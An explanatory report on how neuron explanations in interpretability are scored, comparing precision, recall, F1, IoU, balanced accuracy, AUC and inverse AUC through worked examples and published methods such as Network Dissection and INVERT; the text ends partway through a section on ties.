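# AUC, activation difference and correlation as scores for neuron explanations

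## Neuron activations, concept labels and what it means for a label to fit

A neuron explanation is a short text, such as "table lamps", that describes which inputs activate one small part of an artificial neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, want explanations for thousands of neurons at a time, and since 2017 they have had programs that write them. Some of these explanations are right, some are roughly right, and some describe something that merely tends to appear in the same pictures as whatever activates the neuron. To tell these apart, researchers compare each explanation with the neuron's behaviour on a set of inputs and compute a score. The formulas for that score include precision, recall, AUC (the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking), the difference between two mean activations, and correlation.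 Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many popular formulas give nearly the same score after massive changes to the data being scored, so a wrong explanation can score about as well as the right one.

### Units and their labels

A *unit* is any part of a network that gives one number, its activation, for each input. The simplest unit is a single neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a channel gives a grid of numbers, one per image region, so the grid has to be reduced to a single number first. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024), a framework for scoring the labels of vision neurons, averages over the grid. As a result, a strong response in a small corner of the image can give a lower activation than a weak response everywhere. A weighted sum of several neurons is also a unit, as is a feature of a sparse autoencoder,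 a second network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. Below, "neuron" means any of these units.

Papers also call a neuron's label an explanation, a description or a concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions where a neuron was most active with pixel-by-pixel human annotations of about 1,200 concepts, and labeled the neuron with the concept that overlapped most. One of its examples is a neuron in a scene classifier that responds to table lamps. Many newer methods use a model that can describe pictures to identify what a few of the most strongly activating images have in common, so the label doesn't have to come from a fixed list.

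A label written this way sounds plausible whether or not it is true. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) shows a sparse-autoencoder feature whose top images yielded the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". A second method added the feature to a model's processing of a blank white image and asked the model what it saw. The model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small dark berries, but no bird. The bird was in the top images because birds sit on branches. The paper also examines the 300 features where the two methods' scores differed most. In one of its two models, the top-image method labelled a background feature as an animal 125 times when the images came with a heatmap of the activation, and 19 times when everything except the active regions was blanked out. These features were selected for disagreement,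 so the counts don't estimate how often labels go wrong in general. They do show that the same feature can get a right or a wrong label depending on how the images are presented.

A more general reason to want a score is that, as Kopf and colleagues point out, the top images come from the extreme tail of a neuron's activations and may not represent the rest of its behaviour. Even if a label fits the top fifteen images perfectly, it hasn't been tested on the other ten thousand.

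### The goal: predicting activations from the label

Whether a label fits depends on what it is for. This report adopts the goal of Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, that a label should be a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. Someone who knows only the label should be able to look at a new picture and predict whether the neuron will be active on it.

A label could instead describe how the network's output changes when an experimenter raises or lowers the neuron's activation. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) treat tests of this effect as a separate family. A complete account of a neuron may well need two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of its effect on the output.

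### The activation vector and the concept vector

Scoring starts with a *probing dataset*, a collection of inputs on which to compare the neuron and the label. It should not overlap with the images that produced the label, because a hypothesis should not be tested on the data that suggested it. Running the network on every input takes little compute and gives the neuron's exact activations, which form the *activation vector* *a*, with one entry aᵢ for each input *i*.

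The *concept vector* is a second list *c* of the same length. Its entry cᵢ is 1 if the label applies to input *i*, 0 if it does not, or something in between when the source gives a probability or a share of votes. A score is a function of *a* and *c*, and people disagree about which function to use. For vision neurons, the lists usually have one entry per image, but they can also have one per pixel or, in language models, one per token (a word or piece of a word).

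Unlike the activations, the concept vector has to come from somewhere outside the network, and there are four usual sources.

- Dataset labels: people have already annotated the images with classes or objects, which works as long as the label is on their list.
- Human raters: paid workers look at each image and say whether the label applies.
- Pseudo-labels: a model that matches pictures with text, such as SigLIP, estimates the probability that the label applies to each image.
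- Prompts: a text-to-image generator receives the label as its prompt, the resulting pictures count as 1, and a set of ordinary control images counts as 0.

Having people judge which images a label applies to is expensive and error-prone. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three raters check every image in a dataset, for one neuron and one label, costs about 600 US dollars. It also reports that raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk contradicted the dataset's own annotations 13% of the time, measured on five neurons with unambiguous labels such as "lizard". This error rate is a serious problem because most concepts are rare. Suppose a label truly applies to 100 images out of 10,000, and a single rater errs on 13% of images of either kind. The rater will correctly tick about 87 of the 100 and wrongly tick about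 1,287 of the other 9,900, so most of the 1s in that concept vector will be mistakes. Averaging several raters helps, but a low score can still result from a bad concept vector rather than a bad label.

### Active, inactive, and how often

Activations are real numbers, but several metrics require binary values. Researchers usually count a neuron as active on an input if its activation reaches some threshold, and as inactive otherwise. They often choose a share α, say 5%, and set the threshold so that the 5% of inputs with the highest activations count as active. For concept vectors with fractional entries, values of 0.5 and above become 1 and the rest become 0.

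Nobody has a principled way to choose α. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tune it for each metric on a small set of held-out neurons, and remark that one value rarely suits all neurons. The choice determines which inputs count as activating a neuron, so it also affects which concept the neuron seems to represent. Bau and colleagues worked with image regions and set the threshold so that only 0.5% of all activations exceed it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of their method, reports that a tighter threshold makes the method miss some objects, while a looser one makes it match neurons with general things like colours, textures and large regions.

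Some units have a natural threshold between active and inactive. Sparse autoencoders set most of their features to exactly zero on any given input, so Ferrando and colleagues count a feature as active wherever its value is above zero. Feldhus and Kopf give the same rule for neurons in language models.

*Activation frequency* is the share of inputs on which the unit is active. With a zero threshold, it depends on the unit and the dataset, while with a top-5% threshold it is 5% for every neuron by construction. Zero-threshold frequencies vary widely. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), a study of sparse-autoencoder features in a network that detects faked images, distinguishes exclusive features, which are active on a few specific images, from generic ones, which are active on many. For language models, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reserves the word "dense" for features that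 are active on more than 10% of inputs. Most units that people want to label are active far less often than that, partly because most concepts are rare and partly because the training of sparse autoencoders rewards infrequent activation. This matters for nearly every metric, since a metric that works when half of the images activate the neuron may stop working when one in a thousand does.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

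Once a threshold determines which inputs count as activating a unit, a label can be wrong in two ways. It is *too narrow* if it misses inputs that activate the unit, and *too broad* if it covers inputs that do not.

A label is narrow if it names only one of several unrelated things that a neuron responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle property, perhaps a shape, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing that unites them. If a labelling program calls this neuron "cat faces", the label correctly names one thing the neuron responds to but omits the cars.

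How common this is depends on how one counts. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), about 85% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts. That count is a strict one, because it takes in the whole range of activations, and a neuron escapes only if the labels for its weak responses are related to the labels for its strong ones. A looser count would give a lower figure. But there is broad agreement that the phenomenon, *polysemanticity*, is ordinary; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, attributes it to networks that pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons. Labelling methods have not fully caught up. Describe-and-Dissect, the method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), gives each neuron a single label in its standard form, even though the same work describes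 many neurons in the middle layers as encoding several unrelated concepts. (It offers a variant with several labels.)

The opposite mistake is to label a neuron "bird" when it is active only on birds in flight. The label also covers birds on branches, on water and in cages, and the neuron is inactive on all of them. This error is easy to make from top images, because they all contain a bird and none shows a perched one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng classify many so-called spurious correlations as this error, in which all the strongly activating images share a concept but the neuron is inactive on plenty of other images that contain it.

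A label can be both too narrow and too broad. "Cat" for the InceptionV1 neuron leaves out the cars, and it also covers a photograph of a cat's back that shows neither face nor legs. Both definitions depend on the threshold, so moving it can turn a good label into a bad one. For example, if a neuron's activations are around 10 for birds in flight and around 3 for perched birds, "bird" fits with a threshold of 2 but is too broad with a threshold of 5.

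### An example with 10,000 images

Metrics are easier to compare on an example where the correct label is indisputable. One such example is a neuron whose activation is 1 on exactly 100 images in a probing dataset of 10,000 and 0 on the other 9,900. Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same active set, and the activation frequency is 0.01. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng simulate idealised neurons of this kind, with frequencies from just under one half down to one in ten thousand.

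Suppose that the 100 images show birds in flight, and that three programs have proposed three labels:

- the exact label, "bird in flight", which applies to those 100 images and no others;
- the narrow label, "gull in flight", which applies to 50 of the 100 and to nothing else;
- the broad label, "bird", which applies to all 100 and also to 100 pictures of perched birds.

Crossing each concept vector with the activation vector sorts the 10,000 images into four groups.

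| Label | Active, label applies | Inactive, label applies | Active, label does not apply | Inactive, label does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Narrow | 50 | 0 | 50 | 9,900 |
| Broad | 100 | 100 | 0 | 9,800 |

If we treat the activations as the truth and the label as a prediction of them, the four columns are the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The narrow label has 50 errors, all false negatives, and the broad label has 100, all false positives. Both counts are small compared with the last column, which has at least 9,800 images that neither activate the neuron nor fall under the label.

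## Precision and recall

Precision and recall depend only on the first three columns of that table, so the 9,800 or more images in the last column have no effect on them. *Recall* is the share of activating inputs to which the label applies. *Precision* is the share of inputs under the label that activate the neuron. If TP, FP and FN stand for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, then

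recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

A label whose only fault is that it is too narrow produces false negatives, which lower recall but leave precision perfect. If its only fault is that it is too broad, it produces false positives, which lower precision but leave recall perfect.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate this with a probing dataset of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their imaginary neuron is active on only the first three, so the correct label is "pet".

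| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

"Animal" covers all three pets, so it has the same recall as "pet". "Cat" misses two of the three pets, but the one picture it covers activates the neuron, so its precision is perfect. A program that chose labels by recall could return "animal" instead of "pet", and one that chose by precision could return "cat".

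In the example with 10,000 images, "gull in flight" has a recall of 50/100 = 0.5 and a precision of 50/50 = 1, while "bird" has a recall of 100/100 = 1 and a precision of 100/200 = 0.5. More extreme labels can still get a perfect score on one of the two measures. "Photograph" applies to all 10,000 images and has a recall of 1, and a label so specific that it fits only one of the 100 flying birds has a precision of 1.

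### The two names can swap

Both definitions treat the activations as the truth and the label as a prediction of them. One can equally treat the label as the truth and the neuron as a classifier for it. False positives then become false negatives and vice versa, which swaps the names "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call the choice arbitrary, and papers differ in which one they make.

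In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the images that activate a neuron most strongly and measured the share that fit a concept. They called this share "precision", but it is recall in the terms used here. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) matches units to concepts from the lexical database HowNet and uses "recall" for the extent to which a unit covers the things that belong to the concept, which is precision here. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model writes ten new texts that resemble a feature's activating texts, and "sensitivity" is the share of them that activate the feature. Statisticians use "sensitivity" as a synonym for recall, but this quantity is closest to precision here, with resemblance to the examples used in place of a label.

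The safest way to tell precision from recall is by the denominator. This report calls the quantity recall if the denominator counts activating inputs, and precision if it counts inputs the label applies to.

### Asking people about the top images

Perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label is to show people the images that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. The images shown are the active set for a very high threshold, and the score is the share of them that the label fits. This measures only recall, because the raters never see an image on which the neuron is inactive and so cannot find false positives.

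Suppose raters see 15 of the 100 flying birds from the example. "Bird in flight" and "bird" both fit all 15, and raters who answer literally would also accept "animal". Some studies ask raters to grade how well the label matches the whole group of images, and a rater may then mark down a label for sounding vague. But the rater has no evidence about whether the neuron is active on other animals.

Zhou and colleagues used an early version of this procedure. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 60 top images for a neuron, each cropped to the region that activated it. They named the common theme and then marked the images that did not fit. Each worker therefore judged their own label on the same images they had used to write it, which favours a high score. The researchers also mixed in three images with strongly negative scores that workers had to reject before they could submit. These were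 the only non-activating images in the task, and they were meant to catch careless workers rather than bad labels. About 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%, the cut-off for further analysis.

The method spread largely because it is cheap. The concept vector matters only where the neuron is active, so nobody has to label the rest of the dataset. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues paid six cents for a task of 15 images. At that rate, three raters can check a neuron's top 15 images for 18 cents, while having them check every image would cost about 600 dollars. The same study cut the cost of a score that reflects the whole dataset to 72 cents by choosing carefully which images to show, so cost is now a weaker reason to rate only the top images. Network Dissection and Describe-and-Dissect both relied on ratings of top images, as did CLIP-Dissect, a labelling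 method that Oikarinen and Weng themselves published in 2023.

A label's recall can be well below what these ratings indicate when weaker activations are also counted. In a comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, two labelling methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers suspect that one reason is that these methods wrote overly specific labels, which fitted the strongest activations but missed the weaker ones.

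### How a neuron can look interpretable when it isn't

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) give an example from vision in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. One neuron in the image classifier AlexNet has 59 photographs of monarch butterflies among its top 60 images. It scores 0.98 on the measure that Zhou and colleagues used, which easily qualifies it as a butterfly detector. But the dataset holds 1,241 photographs of monarchs that the network classifies correctly. The other 1,182 activate the neuron less strongly than the top 60 do, and for 72 of them its activation is exactly zero. If the neuron counts as active only on its top 60 images, the label "monarch butterfly" has a recall of 0.98 (59 of 60) and a precision of 0.05 (59 of 1,241).

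A year later, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described a related problem in BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They read the sentences that most activated one neuron in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

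Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in the top sentences of 20 out of 25 neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%), so they were mostly not imagining the patterns. However, they also found patterns for 27 out of 33 random directions (weighted sums of neurons with random weights), or 82%. A readable pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron is special. Across the four text collections in the study, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

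Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to resemble one another, and each text collection occupies its own region of the space. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng add that reading only the top sentences measures only recall. Both explanations seem right to some extent, and they have different remedies. If the Quora collection holds many questions about songs that do not activate the neuron, measuring precision would show that the label is wrong without any new data. But a label could have high precision and high recall on Quora and still be useless on Wikipedia, and no formula can correct for a probing dataset that is too uniform.

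The problem persists in sparse autoencoders. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shows that some features activate most strongly on texts with an obvious theme, but often stay inactive on new texts with the same theme.

### F1 and IoU

The simplest remedy is to combine the two ratios into one score. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

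F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. For "photograph", which has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.505 but F1 is 0.02.

*Intersection over union*, or IoU, divides the number of inputs that are both active and under the label by the number that are at least one of the two:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

In the example with six animals, "pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, so the correct label scores highest.

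F1 and IoU carry the same information. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by TP + FP + FN turns the numerator into 2·IoU and the denominator into 1 + IoU, so

F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always rank labels in the same order. But their averages can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's labels for two neurons have IoUs of 1 and 0, and another method's labels both have an IoU of 0.45. The first method has the higher mean IoU (0.5 against 0.45), but the second has the higher mean F1 (0.62 against 0.5).

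False positives and false negatives count equally in both formulas, so the scores are the same whichever side is treated as the truth. IoU is 50/100 = 0.5 for "gull in flight" and 100/200 = 0.5 for "bird", and both labels have an F1 of 0.67. A label that covers half of the right images therefore scores the same as one that covers all of them plus an equal number of wrong ones. Both score well below the exact label, but the score doesn't show which mistake was made, so it helps to report precision and recall as well.

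F1 combines two ratios, precision and recall, so researchers can also measure each on different data. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest taking recall from cheap ratings of top images and precision from generated images, much as Huang and colleagues combined two sources in their 2023 study of language-model neurons. Ratings of top images are therefore still useful as one half of a score.

The IoU formula can be sound even if the threshold for calling a neuron a detector is too low. Network Dissection, which works on pixels, accepts a neuron as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so the overlap can be as small as 4% of the combined area. Low values are partly expected there, because coarse activation maps rarely follow an object's outline. But Gale and colleagues looked at the neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks, and none reached the 0.75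 cut-off on the top-60 measure.

### What the threshold costs

Precision, recall, F1 and IoU all need a threshold between active and inactive, and a badly placed one can make a correct label look wrong. Suppose the activations in the 10,000-image example vary slightly, with the 100 flying birds still at the top. If the top 5% (500 images) count as active, "bird in flight" has a recall and an IoU of only 0.2, and seems far too narrow. If only the top 0.5% (50 images) count as active, the same label has a precision of 0.5 and seems too broad. Its precision and recall are both 1 only when the threshold matches the neuron's true frequency of 1%.

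Precision and recall vary similarly with the threshold for the butterfly neuron. Gale and colleagues also tried a much lower threshold, chosen to put as many butterflies as possible above it and as many other images as possible below it. Precision was 0.05 at the higher threshold, where "monarch butterfly" is too broad a label. At the lower one, at least 82% of the butterflies count as active, so precision rises to 0.82 or more. But by their count, over 99% of the images above this threshold show something else, so recall falls from 0.98 to less than 0.01 and the label is much too narrow.

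Even a well-placed threshold discards information. An activation just above it counts the same as one ten times larger, so a label that fits the strong activations can get the same score as one that fits the weak ones. Setting the threshold at zero, as is natural for sparse autoencoders, removes the need to choose one but still discards the differences in strength. Scores that use the raw activations did somewhat better in Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's tests on neurons with known concepts. They think this is probably because thresholding loses information and it is difficult to find one threshold for all neurons.

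### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which label and neuron agree. With TN for the number of true negatives,

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Researchers have used accuracy to evaluate concept bottleneck models, networks in which one layer has a neuron for each of a list of human-chosen concepts. Accuracy is useless for rare concepts. If the example dataset contains no submarines, the label "submarine" never applies, but it matches the neuron on all 9,900 inactive images and so has an accuracy of 0.99, the same as "bird".

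| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bird in flight" (exact) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "gull in flight" (narrow) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| "bird" (broad) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| "submarine" (never applies) | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| "photograph" (always applies) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

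The problem gets worse the less often a neuron activates. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng calculate that for an ideal neuron with activation frequency γ, removing half of a perfect label's positives lowers accuracy by γ/2, and doubling them lowers it by γ. If the neuron is active on one image in 10,000, the larger drop is only 0.0001.

*Balanced accuracy* is meant to correct for this imbalance. It averages the accuracy on active inputs, which is recall, and the accuracy on inactive inputs:

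balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

"Submarine" and "photograph" both drop to 0.5, as they should, and the narrow label drops to 0.75. But the broad label scores 0.995, almost the same as the exact one, even though half of the images it covers are false positives. The formula divides those 100 false positives by the 9,900 inactive images, which gives only about 1%. To score as low as "gull in flight", a label that covers all the flying birds would need 4,950 false positives. It would then apply to more than half of the dataset, and only 2% of the images it covers would activate the neuron.

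Treating the label as the truth reverses this bias. The score is then the average of precision and the share of images outside the label that are inactive, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call *inverse balanced accuracy*. On this score, "bird" gets 0.75 and "gull in flight" gets 0.997. Gale and colleagues chose their lower threshold using informedness, which is twice the inverse balanced accuracy minus one. At that threshold, their butterfly neuron has an informedness of 0.82, or an inverse balanced accuracy of 0.91, even though nearly all the images that activate it show something other than a monarch butterfly.

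## AUC and inverse AUC

Balanced accuracy requires binary labels, but the concept vector often holds graded values, such as the probability that SigLIP assigns to "bird in flight" for each image. Rounding these values at 0.5 discards the difference between clear and doubtful cases, which AUC preserves by scoring the ranking of the inputs.

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of positives above a cut-off against the share of negatives above it, as the cut-off falls through all the values. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher value than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half.

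Suppose a label has values of 0.9 and 0.4 on two images that activate a neuron, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on three images that do not. Pairing each activating image with each non-activating one gives six pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the activating image has the higher value, 0.5 if the values are equal, and 0 otherwise. The image with 0.9 has the higher value in all three of its pairs, which adds 3. The activating image with 0.4 has one lower, one equal and one higher value, which adds 1.5. The AUC is therefore 4.5/6 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, a random one gives about 0.5, and a perfectly reversed one gives 0.

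### Two scores with one name

AUC has the same ambiguity as precision and recall, because either the activations or the label can define the positives. Let w(x, y) be 1 if x is greater than y, ½ if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. The score that this report calls *AUC* takes the activations as the truth:

AUC = sum of w(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs of an active input i and an inactive input j, divided by the number of such pairs

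*Inverse AUC* takes the label as the truth and the activations as the values to rank:

inverse AUC = sum of w(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all pairs of an input i under the label and an input j outside it, divided by the number of such pairs

AUC requires a threshold on the neuron's activations to decide which inputs are active, but the concept values can be graded. Inverse AUC uses the raw activations instead and requires binary concept labels.

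The term "inverse AUC" comes from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng. CoSy and the labelling method INVERT both use inverse AUC under the name "AUC". Among the published evaluations that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng classify, only a 2023 crowdsourcing study by Zimmermann and colleagues comes close to AUC in the sense used here. Participants in that study saw a group of strongly activating images instead of a text label and judged whether a new image resembled them. "AUC" in a paper on neuron labels is therefore more likely to be inverse AUC.

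The difference matters a lot in the example with 10,000 images, where 100 flying birds activate the neuron. AUC uses 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs, each with one image that activates the neuron and one that doesn't.

- "Gull in flight" applies to 50 of the active images, which win all of their 495,000 pairs. The other 50 tie in all of theirs, so the AUC is 0.75.
- "Bird" applies to all 100 active images. They win 980,000 pairs and tie in the 10,000 where the inactive image shows a perched bird, so the AUC is 0.995.

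Inverse AUC reverses the result. "Gull in flight" gives 50 × 9,950 = 497,500 pairs. The gulls rank higher in all except 2,500, where they tie with the other flying birds, so the score is 0.997. "Bird" gives 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs. The flying birds rank higher in their half of these and the perched birds tie in theirs, so the score is 0.75.

These are the same numbers that balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy gave, because AUC equals balanced accuracy when both vectors contain only zeros and ones. If *R* is recall and *S* is the share of inactive inputs that fall outside the label, a random pair is a win with probability R·S and a tie with probability R(1 − S) + (1 − R)S. Adding the wins to half of the ties gives (R + S)/2, which is balanced accuracy. AUC therefore has the same bias as balanced accuracy on such vectors. Graded values change the numbers but don't remove the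 cause of the bias.

### Why the errors disappear for rare concepts

As in balanced accuracy, the 100 perched birds hardly affect the score of "bird", because they appear in only about 1% of the pairs. The other pairs compare a flying bird with an unrelated image, such as a submarine or a teapot, and "bird" gets all of these pairs right. Inverse AUC likewise hardly penalizes "gull in flight" for leaving out the other flying birds, because those 50 images are only 0.5% of the images outside the label.

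The effect depends on the activation frequency γ. Suppose a broad label covers every activating input and equally many others. Its false positives make up γ/(1 − γ) of the inactive inputs, and each of them ties instead of losing, so AUC drops by

γ / (2(1 − γ))

If a narrow label covers half of the activating inputs, the missed ones make up γ/(2 − γ) of the inputs outside the label, and inverse AUC drops by

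γ / (2(2 − γ))

Both drops shrink almost in proportion to γ.

| Activation frequency | AUC of the broad label | Inverse AUC of the narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 0.9997 |

At 10%, a careful reader could still tell these labels from the exact one, which scores 1. At 0.1%, the difference is smaller than the noise in almost any real concept vector. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng simulated the same situation and found the same decline. (Their printed drops for AUC are about one and a half times as large as their own formula implies, for example 0.084 instead of 0.056 at a frequency of 10%. Their figures for inverse AUC match the formula.)

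The AUC of the narrow label and the inverse AUC of the broad label stay at 0.75 at every frequency. Each score is a usable test for one kind of error, much like recall and precision, but a value of 0.997 is easily mistaken for a measure of the label's overall quality.

### INVERT: searching for labels by inverse AUC

Bias in a score matters more when a program uses the score to choose labels, because the search will favor labels whose scores are inflated by the bias. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced INVERT in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. It looks for the label with the highest inverse AUC for a given neuron, and needs a dataset with image-level labels. For most of their experiments, they used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from the lexical database WordNet.

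A label in INVERT can combine several of these concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program uses a beam search:

1. It scores every single concept and its negation, and keeps the best few, say three.
2. It joins each of these to every concept and every negation, once with AND and once with OR, and scores the results. With 1,473 concepts and three survivors, this makes 17,676 candidates.
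3. It again keeps the best three, and repeats the second step until the labels reach a length set in advance.

Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the standard search often returns labels that are precise but apply to few images. To study this, they examined 50 random neurons from the last layer before the output in each of four image classifiers. The highest-scoring labels were typically single ImageNet classes, each covering 0.1% of the images.

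With real, graded activations, a narrow label can score higher than the correct one. Suppose the gulls in the example activate the neuron most strongly, while each of the other flying birds outranks only 90% of the images that show no flying bird. "Bird in flight" has an inverse AUC of 0.95, the average of 1 for the gulls and 0.9 for the rest, while "gull in flight" still scores 1. A search by inverse AUC would return "gull in flight", even though the neuron also responds to the other flying birds.

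INVERT's remedy is a limit on size. The user can require that a label cover at least a share α of the images and at most a share β, which is never above one half. For a neuron in the network ResNet18, raising α changed the label as follows:

| Label | Share of images covered | Inverse AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
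| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

Bykov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between simplicity and precision. Longer formulas recover some of the loss, because the program can combine several well-fitting classes into a large enough label. But the table cannot show which label is right. The decline to 0.823 is evidence that the neuron doesn't respond equally to all the vehicles in the last row. The difference between 0.960 and 0.923 is harder to interpret, because inverse AUC hardly penalises the first label for any trucks it leaves out.

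A minimum size is also an imprecise fix, because the user has to choose it without knowing how often the neuron should be active. If α is 1%, a neuron that responds to a single ImageNet class must get a label about ten times too broad, while a neuron that responds to 5% of the images can still get a label that misses four fifths of those images.

INVERT also includes a significance test. Inverse AUC is a rescaled form of the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether two groups of numbers come from the same distribution. Here, one group is the neuron's activations where the label applies, and the other is its activations where the label doesn't apply. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

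This test can rule out a label that is no better than chance, but not one that is too narrow. Both "gull in flight" and "bird" would pass easily. An ordinary p-value is also valid only if the label was chosen without looking at the activations, whereas INVERT picks the best of thousands of candidates. If a neuron's activations were pure noise, about 74 of the 1,473 single concepts would still be significant at the usual level of 0.05. Testing the chosen label on fresh images would solve this problem.

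### What inverse AUC gains

The main advantage of inverse AUC is that it needs no activation threshold. In the earlier variant of the example where the activations vary slightly, counting the top 5% as active reduced the IoU of "bird in flight" to 0.2. The same threshold reduces AUC to 0.6. Inverse AUC stays at 1 because every image of a flying bird still has a higher activation than every image without one.

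INVERT also works without segmentation masks, the pixel-by-pixel annotations that Network Dissection requires. It can therefore use many more datasets, and combining image-level labels takes much less computing time than combining masks.

As Kopf and colleagues point out, the score is also stable against outliers. If the largest activation rises from 10 to 10,000, the ranking doesn't change, so the score doesn't either. But like a threshold, the score can also hide real differences in activation strength.

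Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output neurons of image classifiers, where the correct label is the class that the neuron predicts. INVERT found the right class for 73% of the neurons in ResNet18, 82% in GoogleNet and 87% in DenseNet161, while Network Dissection found it for about 19% in each. ImageNet has no segmentation masks, so the researchers made rough ones from bounding boxes, which probably put Network Dissection at a disadvantage. On two segmentation networks with proper masks, the methods were nearly equal (95% against 99% on one, and 95% for both on the other). Output neurons also favour INVERT, because its preference for single classes does no harm when the right answer is a single class.

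A label can have a nearly perfect inverse AUC and almost no overlap with the regions where the neuron is active. For hidden neurons in a late layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, INVERT's two-concept labels had an average inverse AUC of 0.997 but an average IoU of only 0.002. Compositional Explanations, which runs a similar search by IoU, found labels with an IoU of 0.076 and an inverse AUC of 0.83. Some of the gap arises because the IoU here compares pixels, while INVERT ignores where in an image an object is. Labels that cover very few images may account for more of it.

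Insensitivity to missing positives can also be useful. One neuron in ResNet18 got the label "African chameleon" from the ordinary ImageNet concepts. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an inverse AUC of 0.99. Their concept vector marked every original ImageNet image as free of Chinese text, although some have Chinese watermarks. IoU would have counted those watermarked images as errors if they activated the neuron, but inverse AUC barely changes when a few positives are missing. CoSy benefits in the same way, since its control images may show the concept.

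### When ties count as losses

Kopf and colleagues define their score with a strict inequality, as do Bykov and colleagues. A pair counts only if the image under the label has the higher activation, so a tie adds nothing, whereas the formula above would add one half. This makes little difference for activations that vary continuously, because ties are rare. But a sparse-autoencoder feature is exactly zero on most inputs, so most pairs can be ties.

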